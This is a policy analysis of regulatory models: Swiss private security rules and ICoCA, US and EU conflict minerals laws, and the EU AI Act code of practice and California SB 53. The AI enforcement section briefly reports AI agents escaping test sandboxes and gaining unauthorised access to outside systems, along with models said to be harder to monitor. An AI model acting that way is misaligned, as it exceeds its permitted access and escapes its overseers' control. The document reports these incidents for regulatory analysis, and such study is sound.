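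The wider definition may also have extended the Swiss duty to join the Association without any decision by the Swiss authorities. A manufacturer that provided no "security services" under the old Code had a good argument that it could not join, and could ask the Association to confirm this. Under the new definition it may be eligible, and would then have to join. The fixed reference in Article 7 prevents the Association from changing the rules of conduct that Swiss law enforces, but the duty to join depends on eligibility, which the Association decides.

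### What the Association checks

The ordinance requires only that companies be members of ICoCA, and a company can be a member before it is certified. A case study on the ICoCA website overstates the law when it describes the act as requiring companies to be "ICoCA certified".

New companies can join as Transitional Members and must obtain certification within a period set in the Association's articles. To become a Certified Member, a company has to meet a national or international standard that the board recognises as consistent with the Code, and provide any further information the board needs. A company that misses its deadline loses its membership until it qualifies.

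A company that misses the Association's certification deadline may be able to become an Affiliate, a non-voting category with no such deadline. Affiliates must still report to the Association and accept its monitoring. It is unclear whether being an Affiliate satisfies Swiss law, since the ordinance refers to "members" and the Code treats members and affiliates as separate groups. If it does not, the company could lose its right to work abroad.

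Certification mainly tests whether a company's systems and policies meet the Code. The Association combines it with other checks:

- accredited independent auditors visit companies periodically, including at their places of work in the field;
- companies submit written assessments of their own performance; and
- the Association gathers information on whether staff and subcontractors are following the rules.

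The Code describes certification as only "one element of a larger effort". A company with an excellent policy on the use of force can still employ a guard who ignores it, and the Association is more likely to learn of this from a complaint or a field visit than from an audit of documents.

If the Association expels a Swiss company, the ministry may not hear of it promptly, because the ordinance leaves it to the expelled company to report the expulsion and does not require the Association to do so. The written assessments are also confidential. Officials may still hear of serious cases through Switzerland's seat on the Association's board, but the act does not provide for this.

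### Objections to the membership duty

The duty applies to few companies. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the implementation of the Federal Act on Private Security Services* (2022) put the world market for private security at about 120 billion francs in 2020 and described Swiss exports as a negligible part of it. Only 44 companies made a declaration in the act's first 28 months.

The Association's case study replies that the Swiss requirement is bringing in more members, which makes it easier for the government to find certified companies. This is plausible. The Association had only about 100 member companies in late 2020, according to FDFA's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct*, so a dozen Swiss recruits would have been noticeable. But the ministry's reports for 2017 and 2025 do not state how many of the declaring companies were members and how many relied on a confirmation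 that they could not join.

Customers' tender requirements have probably brought more companies into the Association than the act has. The Association's secretariat attributes much of its growth to these requirements. Swiss missions in complex environments, for example, may hire only members, and the ministry says this rule has persuaded a number of companies to join. Customers can also require membership from companies that have no Swiss office. The act applies to those companies only if they work as subcontractors for a company it covers.

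A company that dislikes the act can leave Switzerland, as Aegis did. For the government this was hardly a failure, because one of the act's stated aims is to protect Swiss neutrality, which the Basel office had seemed to threaten. According to the Audit Office, the gap in the law before 2015 had led large international security companies to consider setting up in Switzerland. But people who live where Aegis's guards work gained nothing from the move, since the company could continue the same contracts from London.

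Aegis's departure is weaker evidence against the membership duty than against the act as a whole, because the company objected to telling Swiss officials about secret government work. A law that required companies to be members of the Code but not to declare their work in advance would have avoided that conflict, although officials would have known much less about what companies were doing.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can join the Code without complying with it. In response, the Association points to Switzerland's declarations and reviews, which it calls continuous supervision. That is generous, given that there was only one review in each of the last three years. Officials can search a company's premises without notice only if the company has tried to influence them or refused to cooperate, and the act gives them no power to inspect its work in another country. They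 depend on the company's own account, the Association's monitoring and what victims or journalists report.

The ministry prohibited two activities in 2017, neither for a breach of the Code, and none in 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2025. Members may have behaved well, but the ministry had so little independent information that it would have struggled to tell if they had not.

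## Conflict minerals laws in the United States and the EU

The American conflict minerals law requires companies to report publicly on where their minerals come from. The EU law requires importers to check their suppliers, and it lets the European Commission recognise private audit schemes that help them comply. Neither law bans uncertified goods, as the diamond laws do, or makes companies join a scheme, as the Swiss act does.

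Both laws draw on the same voluntary 2010 guide to mineral supply chains, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote with industry and civil society. A company that follows the guide sets up a system for tracking its suppliers, looks for risks in its supply chain, acts on what it finds, supports independent audits of smelters and refiners, and publishes a report every year. The audits focus on smelters because a few plants process ore from many mines. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) cites an official estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone.

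### Section 1502 and the SEC's rule

Congress passed section 1502 in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. Section 1502 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and the countries that border it. Armed groups in eastern Congo were making money from these minerals, for example by charging miners to enter the mines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

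The SEC's rule, *17 CFR 240.13p-1* (2012), applies to any company that files regular reports with the SEC and makes products that need one of the four minerals, or has them made. A listed phone maker must therefore account for the tantalum in its components even if it has never bought ore, but a privately owned competitor has no such duty.

The phone maker must first make a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' country of origin, usually by questioning its suppliers. If it has no reason to think they came from the Congo region, it only has to describe the inquiry on a short form. Otherwise, it must investigate the minerals' source and the companies that handled them. If it still has reason to believe they may have come from the region and not from scrap, it must file a longer conflict minerals report.

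At the investigation stage, the company must follow a "nationally or internationally recognized due diligence framework". The rule does not name the OECD guidance, but in 2012 the SEC identified it as the only available framework that fitted this description. This is looser than either a fixed or an updating reference, because a company could follow a new edition of the guidance, or a different recognised framework, without any change to the rule.

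The SEC also gave weight to private audits. According to GAO, a company may accept its suppliers' assurances if a recognised industry group has designated the smelter "conflict-free" after an independent audit. No official has to approve the industry group's scheme first.

### The free-speech ruling

The SEC's original rule required some companies to state in their reports and on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court rejected most of its case but held that this requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech. The same judges reconsidered after another ruling had widened the government's power to compel disclosures, and reached the same result by two votes to one in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (D.C. Circuit, 2015).

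American courts apply a lenient test to laws that require businesses to include plain facts in their advertising. The majority held that this test did not cover annual reports or statements on company websites. The government therefore had to prove that the measure would materially reduce the harm it was aimed at, but the SEC had already conceded that it could not quantify the benefits.

The judges had to infer how the law was supposed to help. The SEC had expected compliance to cost $3–4 billion at first and $207–609 million a year after that. Presumably, some companies would avoid these costs by boycotting suppliers in the region, which would reduce armed groups' revenue. The majority called this theory "entirely unproven".

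The majority gave a second reason that would apply even under the lenient test, which covers only factual and uncontroversial information. They considered "conflict free" a metaphor that assigns moral responsibility for a war. A company might condemn the war and still deny that its products were tainted. The law defined the phrase, but the majority reasoned that if a definition were enough, the government could define any slogan it liked and force companies to repeat it.

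Judge Srinivasan dissented. He reasoned that companies already disclose many kinds of facts to investors, and he saw no viable objection to making them disclose where a product's materials came from. The full court declined to rehear the case in November 2015, according to Free Speech For People's *DC Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Conflict Minerals Case* (2015).

The ruling removed only the required description, so companies still had to trace their minerals and report what they had done. The difference between reporting facts and repeating the government's verdict also matters for free-speech challenges to AI disclosure laws.

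### What companies still have to file

SEC staff weakened the rule much more than the court did. In April 2014 they said companies no longer had to label their products, and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In April 2017 they said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported only its country-of-origin inquiry.

This relief covers the investigation and the longer report, the only parts of the rule that depend on the OECD guidance. American law still requires companies to follow a recognised framework, but SEC staff have said they will not pursue those that don't. The commissioners could overrule the staff, whose guidance does not bind the commission. As companies prepared their filings for the June 2026 deadline, there had been no notable change since 2017, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1,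 2026*.

Most companies have kept filing. GAO counted 1,321 reports in 2014 and 1,017 in 2023. Industry representatives thought some companies that stopped did not expect the SEC to act against them, although mergers and delistings also reduced the number of reports.

The reports are not very informative. GAO examined a random sample of 100 reports from 2023 and estimated that 63% of companies had reached a preliminary view of their minerals' origin, up from 49% in 2015. However, 62% of those that went on to investigate could not determine the source.

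Republicans in the House of Representatives want to end the duty. Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7085* (2026), in January 2026. The Financial Services Committee approved it a week later by 30 votes to 24, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026). By June it was on the House calendar.

Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, have also asked President Trump to terminate the requirements without waiting for Congress, or at least to revise or waive them. In a letter of 2 June, they argued that the rule had driven American firms out of Central Africa and left its minerals to China (House Financial Services Committee, 2026).

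Ending the rule would be hard to justify. GAO says the president may do so once armed groups are no longer directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it, but researchers who visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups at 29% of them. Waiving the rule would be much easier, because the president only has to find that a waiver serves national security. A waiver can last up to two years, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*.

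### The EU regulation

The EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2017/821* in 2017 and gave importers until January 2021 to prepare. The regulation covers the same four minerals but applies at a different point in the supply chain. It binds anyone who imports the ores or metals into the EU above set annual quantities, whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. It does not cover finished goods, so a company that imports phones containing tantalum has no duties under the regulation, though an importer of tantalum powder may.

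The EU regulation also covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide. Congress named one region, which gave companies a reason to avoid it. A European importer gains less by leaving Congo, since it would still have to check its suppliers elsewhere.

Articles 4 to 7 turn the OECD steps into legal duties. An importer must have a management system that records where its minerals come from, manage the risks it finds, arrange independent audits and disclose what it has done. National authorities check compliance and, if they find a breach, must order the importer to correct it, which is a milder sanction than seizing a parcel of diamonds.

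### Recognition of private audit schemes

Industry was already running audit schemes based on the OECD guidance when the EU adopted its regulation. Article 8 of the regulation lets governments, industry associations and other groups apply to have their schemes recognised. The European Commission cannot start the process itself. When it receives an application, it has to decide whether an importer that properly follows the scheme would comply with the regulation, and it consults the OECD's staff where appropriate.

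The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, applied on 21 June 2019 for recognition of its Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, which audits smelters and refiners. In January 2022 the European Commission told it the scheme did not meet all the criteria. The initiative applied again that May, and in June 2023 OECD staff endorsed how the Commission had carried out its second assessment. The Commission granted recognition in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025), dated 16 October 2025, more than two years after that endorsement and more than six years after the first application. By comparison, the Commission listed the four Antwerp diamond exchanges within a year of the diamond regulation taking effect.

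The first refusal showed that the Commission was willing to find fault with a leading industry scheme, so bureaucracy alone does not explain the long delay. But importers had to comply from January 2021, so they went almost five years without the help that recognition of the scheme was supposed to give them.

An importer covered by the decision can give its national authority proof that it conforms to the recognised scheme instead of a separate audit report. But the importer remains responsible for complying with the regulation, including documenting the minerals' countries of origin, so a smelter that passed its audit could still break the law.

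The decision also covers only smelters and refiners that themselves import minerals into the EU. Companies that import metal do not benefit directly, because the scheme does not audit them. They might benefit indirectly through Article 9, under which the Commission lists responsible smelters and refiners worldwide, taking account of those in recognised schemes. A metal importer that buys only from listed plants does not need its own audit, so the benefit will depend on how many plants outside the EU the Commission lists.

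The European Union's rules require the Commission to check periodically, as appropriate, that a recognized scheme still meets the criteria. The Commission must withdraw recognition if repeated or significant breaches by companies in the scheme result from flaws in the scheme itself. Such flaws could be difficult to establish, because audits of smelters depend on what happens much earlier in the supply chain. A smelter could keep perfect records of ore that was wrongly tagged as coming from an approved mine. In 2022 Global Witness reported that the most widely used system for tagging bags of ore in the region had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, pass as approved.

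### Did the American law reduce violence in Congo?

Congress hoped that armed groups would fight less if they earned less from minerals, and it required GAO to assess whether the rule had promoted peace. GAO's final report, in October 2024, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and some evidence that the violence had spread.

GAO compared districts of eastern Congo month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. It treated a district as strongly affected by the law if Congo's government had banned mining there in 2010 or if a US map of conflict mining zones showed a mine there. The model controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and lasting differences between districts. In the average affected district with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose 43–95% from its level before the law. Districts with tin, tantalum and tungsten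 mines showed no similar increase.

Several academic studies that GAO summarises also found harm. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, whose data end in 2012, found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. Parker and Vadheim suggest that the groups were replacing lost mining income. Nik Stoop and colleagues found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in districts with an average number of gold mines. Jeffrey Bloem, who followed events through 2016, estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo.

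Gold probably explains much of this pattern. It is easy to carry and melt, so buyers struggle to trace it. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule does not cover. Armed groups that could no longer easily sell tin or tantalum had good reason to fight over gold mines. The diamond embargo likewise pushed miners in the Central African Republic towards gold.

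The SEC's staff strongly disputed GAO's findings in a reply printed with the report. They pointed out that GAO had measured the law's effect from July 2010, four years before any company had to disclose anything. During those years, President Joseph Kabila also banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, a coalition of electronics companies began a boycott that April, and the M23 armed group rebelled in 2012. GAO replied that companies and governments had started to act in anticipation of the rule as soon as Congress passed the law.

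The staff also objected that section 1502 applied to all of eastern Congo, which left no unaffected district for comparison. Violence might have risen even more without the law. They cited work by Dirk-Jan Koch and Sara Kinsbergen, who examined whether earlier research had exaggerated the law's unintended effects.

The best evidence for the law comes from Bok Baik and colleagues, who measured its effect from 2014, when companies began to report. They found that the number of conflicts in mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. But according to GAO, they also found that conflict became less likely in districts with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in districts with an average number of gold mines.

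The studies' different starting dates may explain much of their disagreement. Studies that begin in 2010 include the mining ban and the boycott, when buyers left suddenly and few mines could prove that their ore was conflict-free. By 2014 tracing systems had spread to more mines. It is therefore quite plausible that the buyers' abrupt withdrawal did harm and later checks helped at some mines. GAO's estimates up to 2022 are harder to interpret, because violence rose sharply after 2017 for reasons that had little to do with American companies' reports.

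Conditions seem to be better at mines that produce the more traceable minerals. Researchers who visited 829 mines found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 35% of small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, compared with 55% of gold mines. A 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing systems reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. These gains are fragile. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and by June 2024 armed groups including M23 controlled the trade there.

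### Miners' jobs and incomes

Using records from mines that researchers visited between 2009 and 2017, Bloem found that the law reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42–51%. He suggests that losing their jobs gave some miners more reason to join armed groups, which could help explain the rise in violence.

Direct evidence on incomes is weaker. A 2014 Washington Post investigation, quoted in the House Financial Services Committee letter, reported that the law had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty. The newspaper relied on interviews and visits to four large mining areas, which provide good evidence of serious hardship but not of how many people suffered it or how much income they lost. Miners who switched to mining gold may also have recovered some of their earnings.

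The committee's leaders cite these losses as a reason to end the rule now, but repeal would not undo the effects of the mining ban and the boycott, because both began before the SEC adopted the rule. Repeal could make American companies more willing to buy from the region again, while removing one of their reasons to ask who controls the mines.

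## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act lets AI companies use a voluntary code to show that they obey the law, much as the conflict minerals regulation does with private audit schemes. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets out the legal duties. The code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in far more detail how a developer can meet them.

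### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Article 53 applies to the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market. The provider must document how it built and tested the model, and give other businesses the information they need to build products on it. It must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

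Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, which could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text. The provider must:

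- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models; and
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This could give officials an early warning, although the representative will often know only what the provider tells it.

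The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models that were already on the market, it must wait until August 2027, according to its announcement of the code, which the trade agency Portugal Global reproduces.

### What a signature changes

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which risks a company may accept. Until a European technical standard exists, a provider "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

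Signing the code protects a company less than complying with a European standard would. A company that complies with a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means officials must start by assuming that it has met the duties the standard covers. The Act gives signatories of a code no such presumption. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had kept every promise in the code and still broken Article 55, though it would struggle to justify a fine because it has itself declared the code adequate.

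Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code alone. A signatory that ignores a commitment mainly loses its evidence that it has met the matching legal duty, and it can still try to prove compliance in another way. If the Commission imposes a fine, the article also requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

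The European Commission's web page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, officials will concentrate on whether signatories are following the code. The Commission expects providers that don't sign to compare their own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

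Because the Act refers to codes of practice in general and does not name this one, a revised code could replace it without a change to the law, as with an updating reference. But the Commission has to assess whether a code covers the legal duties, so the drafters cannot change what counts as compliance on their own.

### The power to give the code general validity

The Act also gave the Commission a more formal way to endorse a code. Under the original text of Article 56(6), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states.

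The Act does not define general validity. The Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* describes it as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance across the EU. On that reading, general validity would not have made the code compulsory, because a company could still have chosen another way to demonstrate compliance.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power for the general-purpose code. Instead, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, took the simpler step of confirming that the code was adequate. In July 2026 the EU rewrote this part of Article 56 and gave the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

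Article 56(9) gives the Commission a much stronger power. The Commission could write common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Those rules would have applied to every provider, so companies that helped to block the code risked ending up with rules they liked less.

### How the experts wrote the code

Article 56 gives companies a stronger role in drafting the code than it gives campaigners. The AI Office may invite all providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Neither side gets a vote. In the Code Association for security companies, by contrast, three civil society directors can block a decision.

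Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation after the Seoul summit, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald led the work on identifying and assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should manage those risks internally. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert were responsible for transparency and copyright.

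More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, including model providers, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. The chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions three rounds of feedback. The final version came more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

Campaigners complained that access was unequal despite the number of participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, objected that model providers had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to influence the chairs. Companies complained more about the text of the code. Meta, for example, argued that it went well beyond the Act.

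The Commission had reason to listen closely to providers, since it needed them to sign the code and they knew the most about how their models worked. But this also gave providers bargaining power that campaigners lacked.

### What the code requires of a safety framework

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its first commitment is to write a safety framework, the same kind of document that companies promised at Seoul, but with much more detailed instructions. The framework must explain:

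- when the company will run extra tests during a model's development and use;
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including tiers of risk based mainly on what the model can do;
- which safeguards it will need at each tier, and when it expects its models to reach the next one;
- whether governments and other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for managing risk; and
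- how it will update the framework.

Every signatory with such a model must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If the company finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold back its release.

The code also tries to ensure that someone inside the company can challenge a decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies four responsibilities that the framework has to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have the staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. The report includes a detailed checklist because it found this part of the commitment needed the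 most clarification.

Other commitments apply to individual models. Before releasing a model, the company must give the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, and it should normally have independent outsiders test the model. The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Act leaves vague. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

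A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework but has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to reduce systemic risk. California and New York, by contrast, require publication.

### Who signed and who refused

The first 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
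|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that it created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts would damage innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Google signed the whole code but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development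 of AI in Europe.

Several companies that made the Seoul commitments are also missing from the list of signatories, including Nvidia, Samsung and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some may not offer a model in the EU that the Act covers. Any that do are under the same legal duties as the signatories.

The code has made it harder for at least one company that missed the Seoul deadline to ignore its promise. The French developer Mistral signed the code, so it has to give the AI Office a safety framework if any of its models has systemic risk.

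### Fines and the first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. A fine of that size is much harder to treat as a business expense than a civil penalty under the American diamond act.

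The EU amended the Act just before these powers began, but did not postpone them. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed many of the Act's other deadlines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main delay was to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, which companies must now follow from 2027 and 2028. The regulation left the duties in Article 55 unchanged and gave the AI Office a wider enforcement role.

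The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When the European Commission proposed the amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it estimated that the office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time employees, and that it could fill only 15 of these positions by moving existing staff.

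The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented model theft, what access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

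These questions followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

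By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So far, the Commission's only known enforcement against AI developers has been questions like these, with no fines or orders to withdraw a model.

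The AI Office depends heavily on companies to report their own failures, as one incident shows. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not sent the incident report that the Act required. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets deadlines for such reports. But the incident happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines, so a penalty would probably be harder to defend.

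### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this means the Commission cannot act on the test incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

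The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's case would be weaker for a model that never reached the EU market, because the provider might have no duties under Article 55.

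Signing the code could matter here, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A signatory that excluded its internal tests could not easily cite the code as evidence of compliance. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether companies were keeping these commitments. But the promise cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts, so the courts may eventually have to settle the question.

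### Whether companies have a real choice

Critics can reasonably call the code voluntary in name only. Article 55 is so general that the code is the most detailed official account of how to comply. A company that refuses to sign has to find another method, explain how it differs from the code and persuade the same officials who declared the code adequate. In December 2026 Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, non-signatories can choose their methods but have much less say over the goals those methods must meet.

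The Commission answers that the burden comes from the Act. The code, as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes itself as guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones". This is legally correct, and Meta's refusal to sign has not by itself led to any known penalty. The argument is less convincing for details such as the five-day deadline, which is not in the Act. A non-signatory that took six days would not automatically break the law, but it would have to explain why that was not an undue delay.

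This pressure also makes the arrangement useful, because the code would add little to the White House and Seoul pledges if companies could refuse to sign without consequence. Signing is still more voluntary than joining the Code Association, which the Swiss act requires.

### Whether companies write their own standard

The opposite complaint is that the code lets companies write the standard by which officials judge them. The Commission accepts a large role for industry. On its page about the Act's scope and objectives, it says that the law sets the results companies must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to "industry-driven standards and codes of practice", because these can adapt to new technology. However, independent experts wrote this code, and public officials had to approve it.

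Those safeguards make it hard to claim that companies wrote the code. Companies have more control over how it applies to them, because each one proposes its own risk tiers and decides what risk it considers acceptable, so two signatories could follow the same instructions and set quite different limits. The AI Office can challenge a weak framework, since the duty to reduce systemic risk is in the Act and does not depend on the company's criteria. But to succeed, officials need to know enough about the model to show that the limits are too lax.

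EU regulators currently rely heavily on what companies tell them. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

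Who writes the rules will matter more once a European standard is ready. Companies often have a strong presence on the committees that write technical standards, and complying with a European standard would give a developer a presumption of conformity, which complying with the code does not. The Commission would then have to overcome that presumption before it could punish the developer for doing too little.

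## California and New York laws on developers' own safety frameworks

The EU's code specifies in some detail what an AI company's safety framework should contain. California and New York leave most of the content to each company, then make it illegal for the company to break its own rules.

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener. He signed SB 53 only after lawmakers softened it under industry pressure, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

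### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only large developers, those that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, need a safety framework. A start-up with a very powerful model but few customers therefore does not need one yet.

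The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
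- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list does not include harmful manipulation of people, which signatories of the EU code must consider. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review each year who counts as a frontier developer, but it can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

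### The duty to write a framework and follow it

A large developer must publish a framework on its website that covers ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The company decides how to use those standards, so the link to outside rules is much looser than in the diamond or security laws.

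The statute sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can choose a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, as long as it follows its own framework.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days after making a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification. No official has to approve the change or assess the justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the change and its justification several weeks later.

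The report that must accompany each new model might expose this sooner. It has to summarise a large developer's risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for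 five years.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident covers:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
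- harm from a catastrophic risk; and
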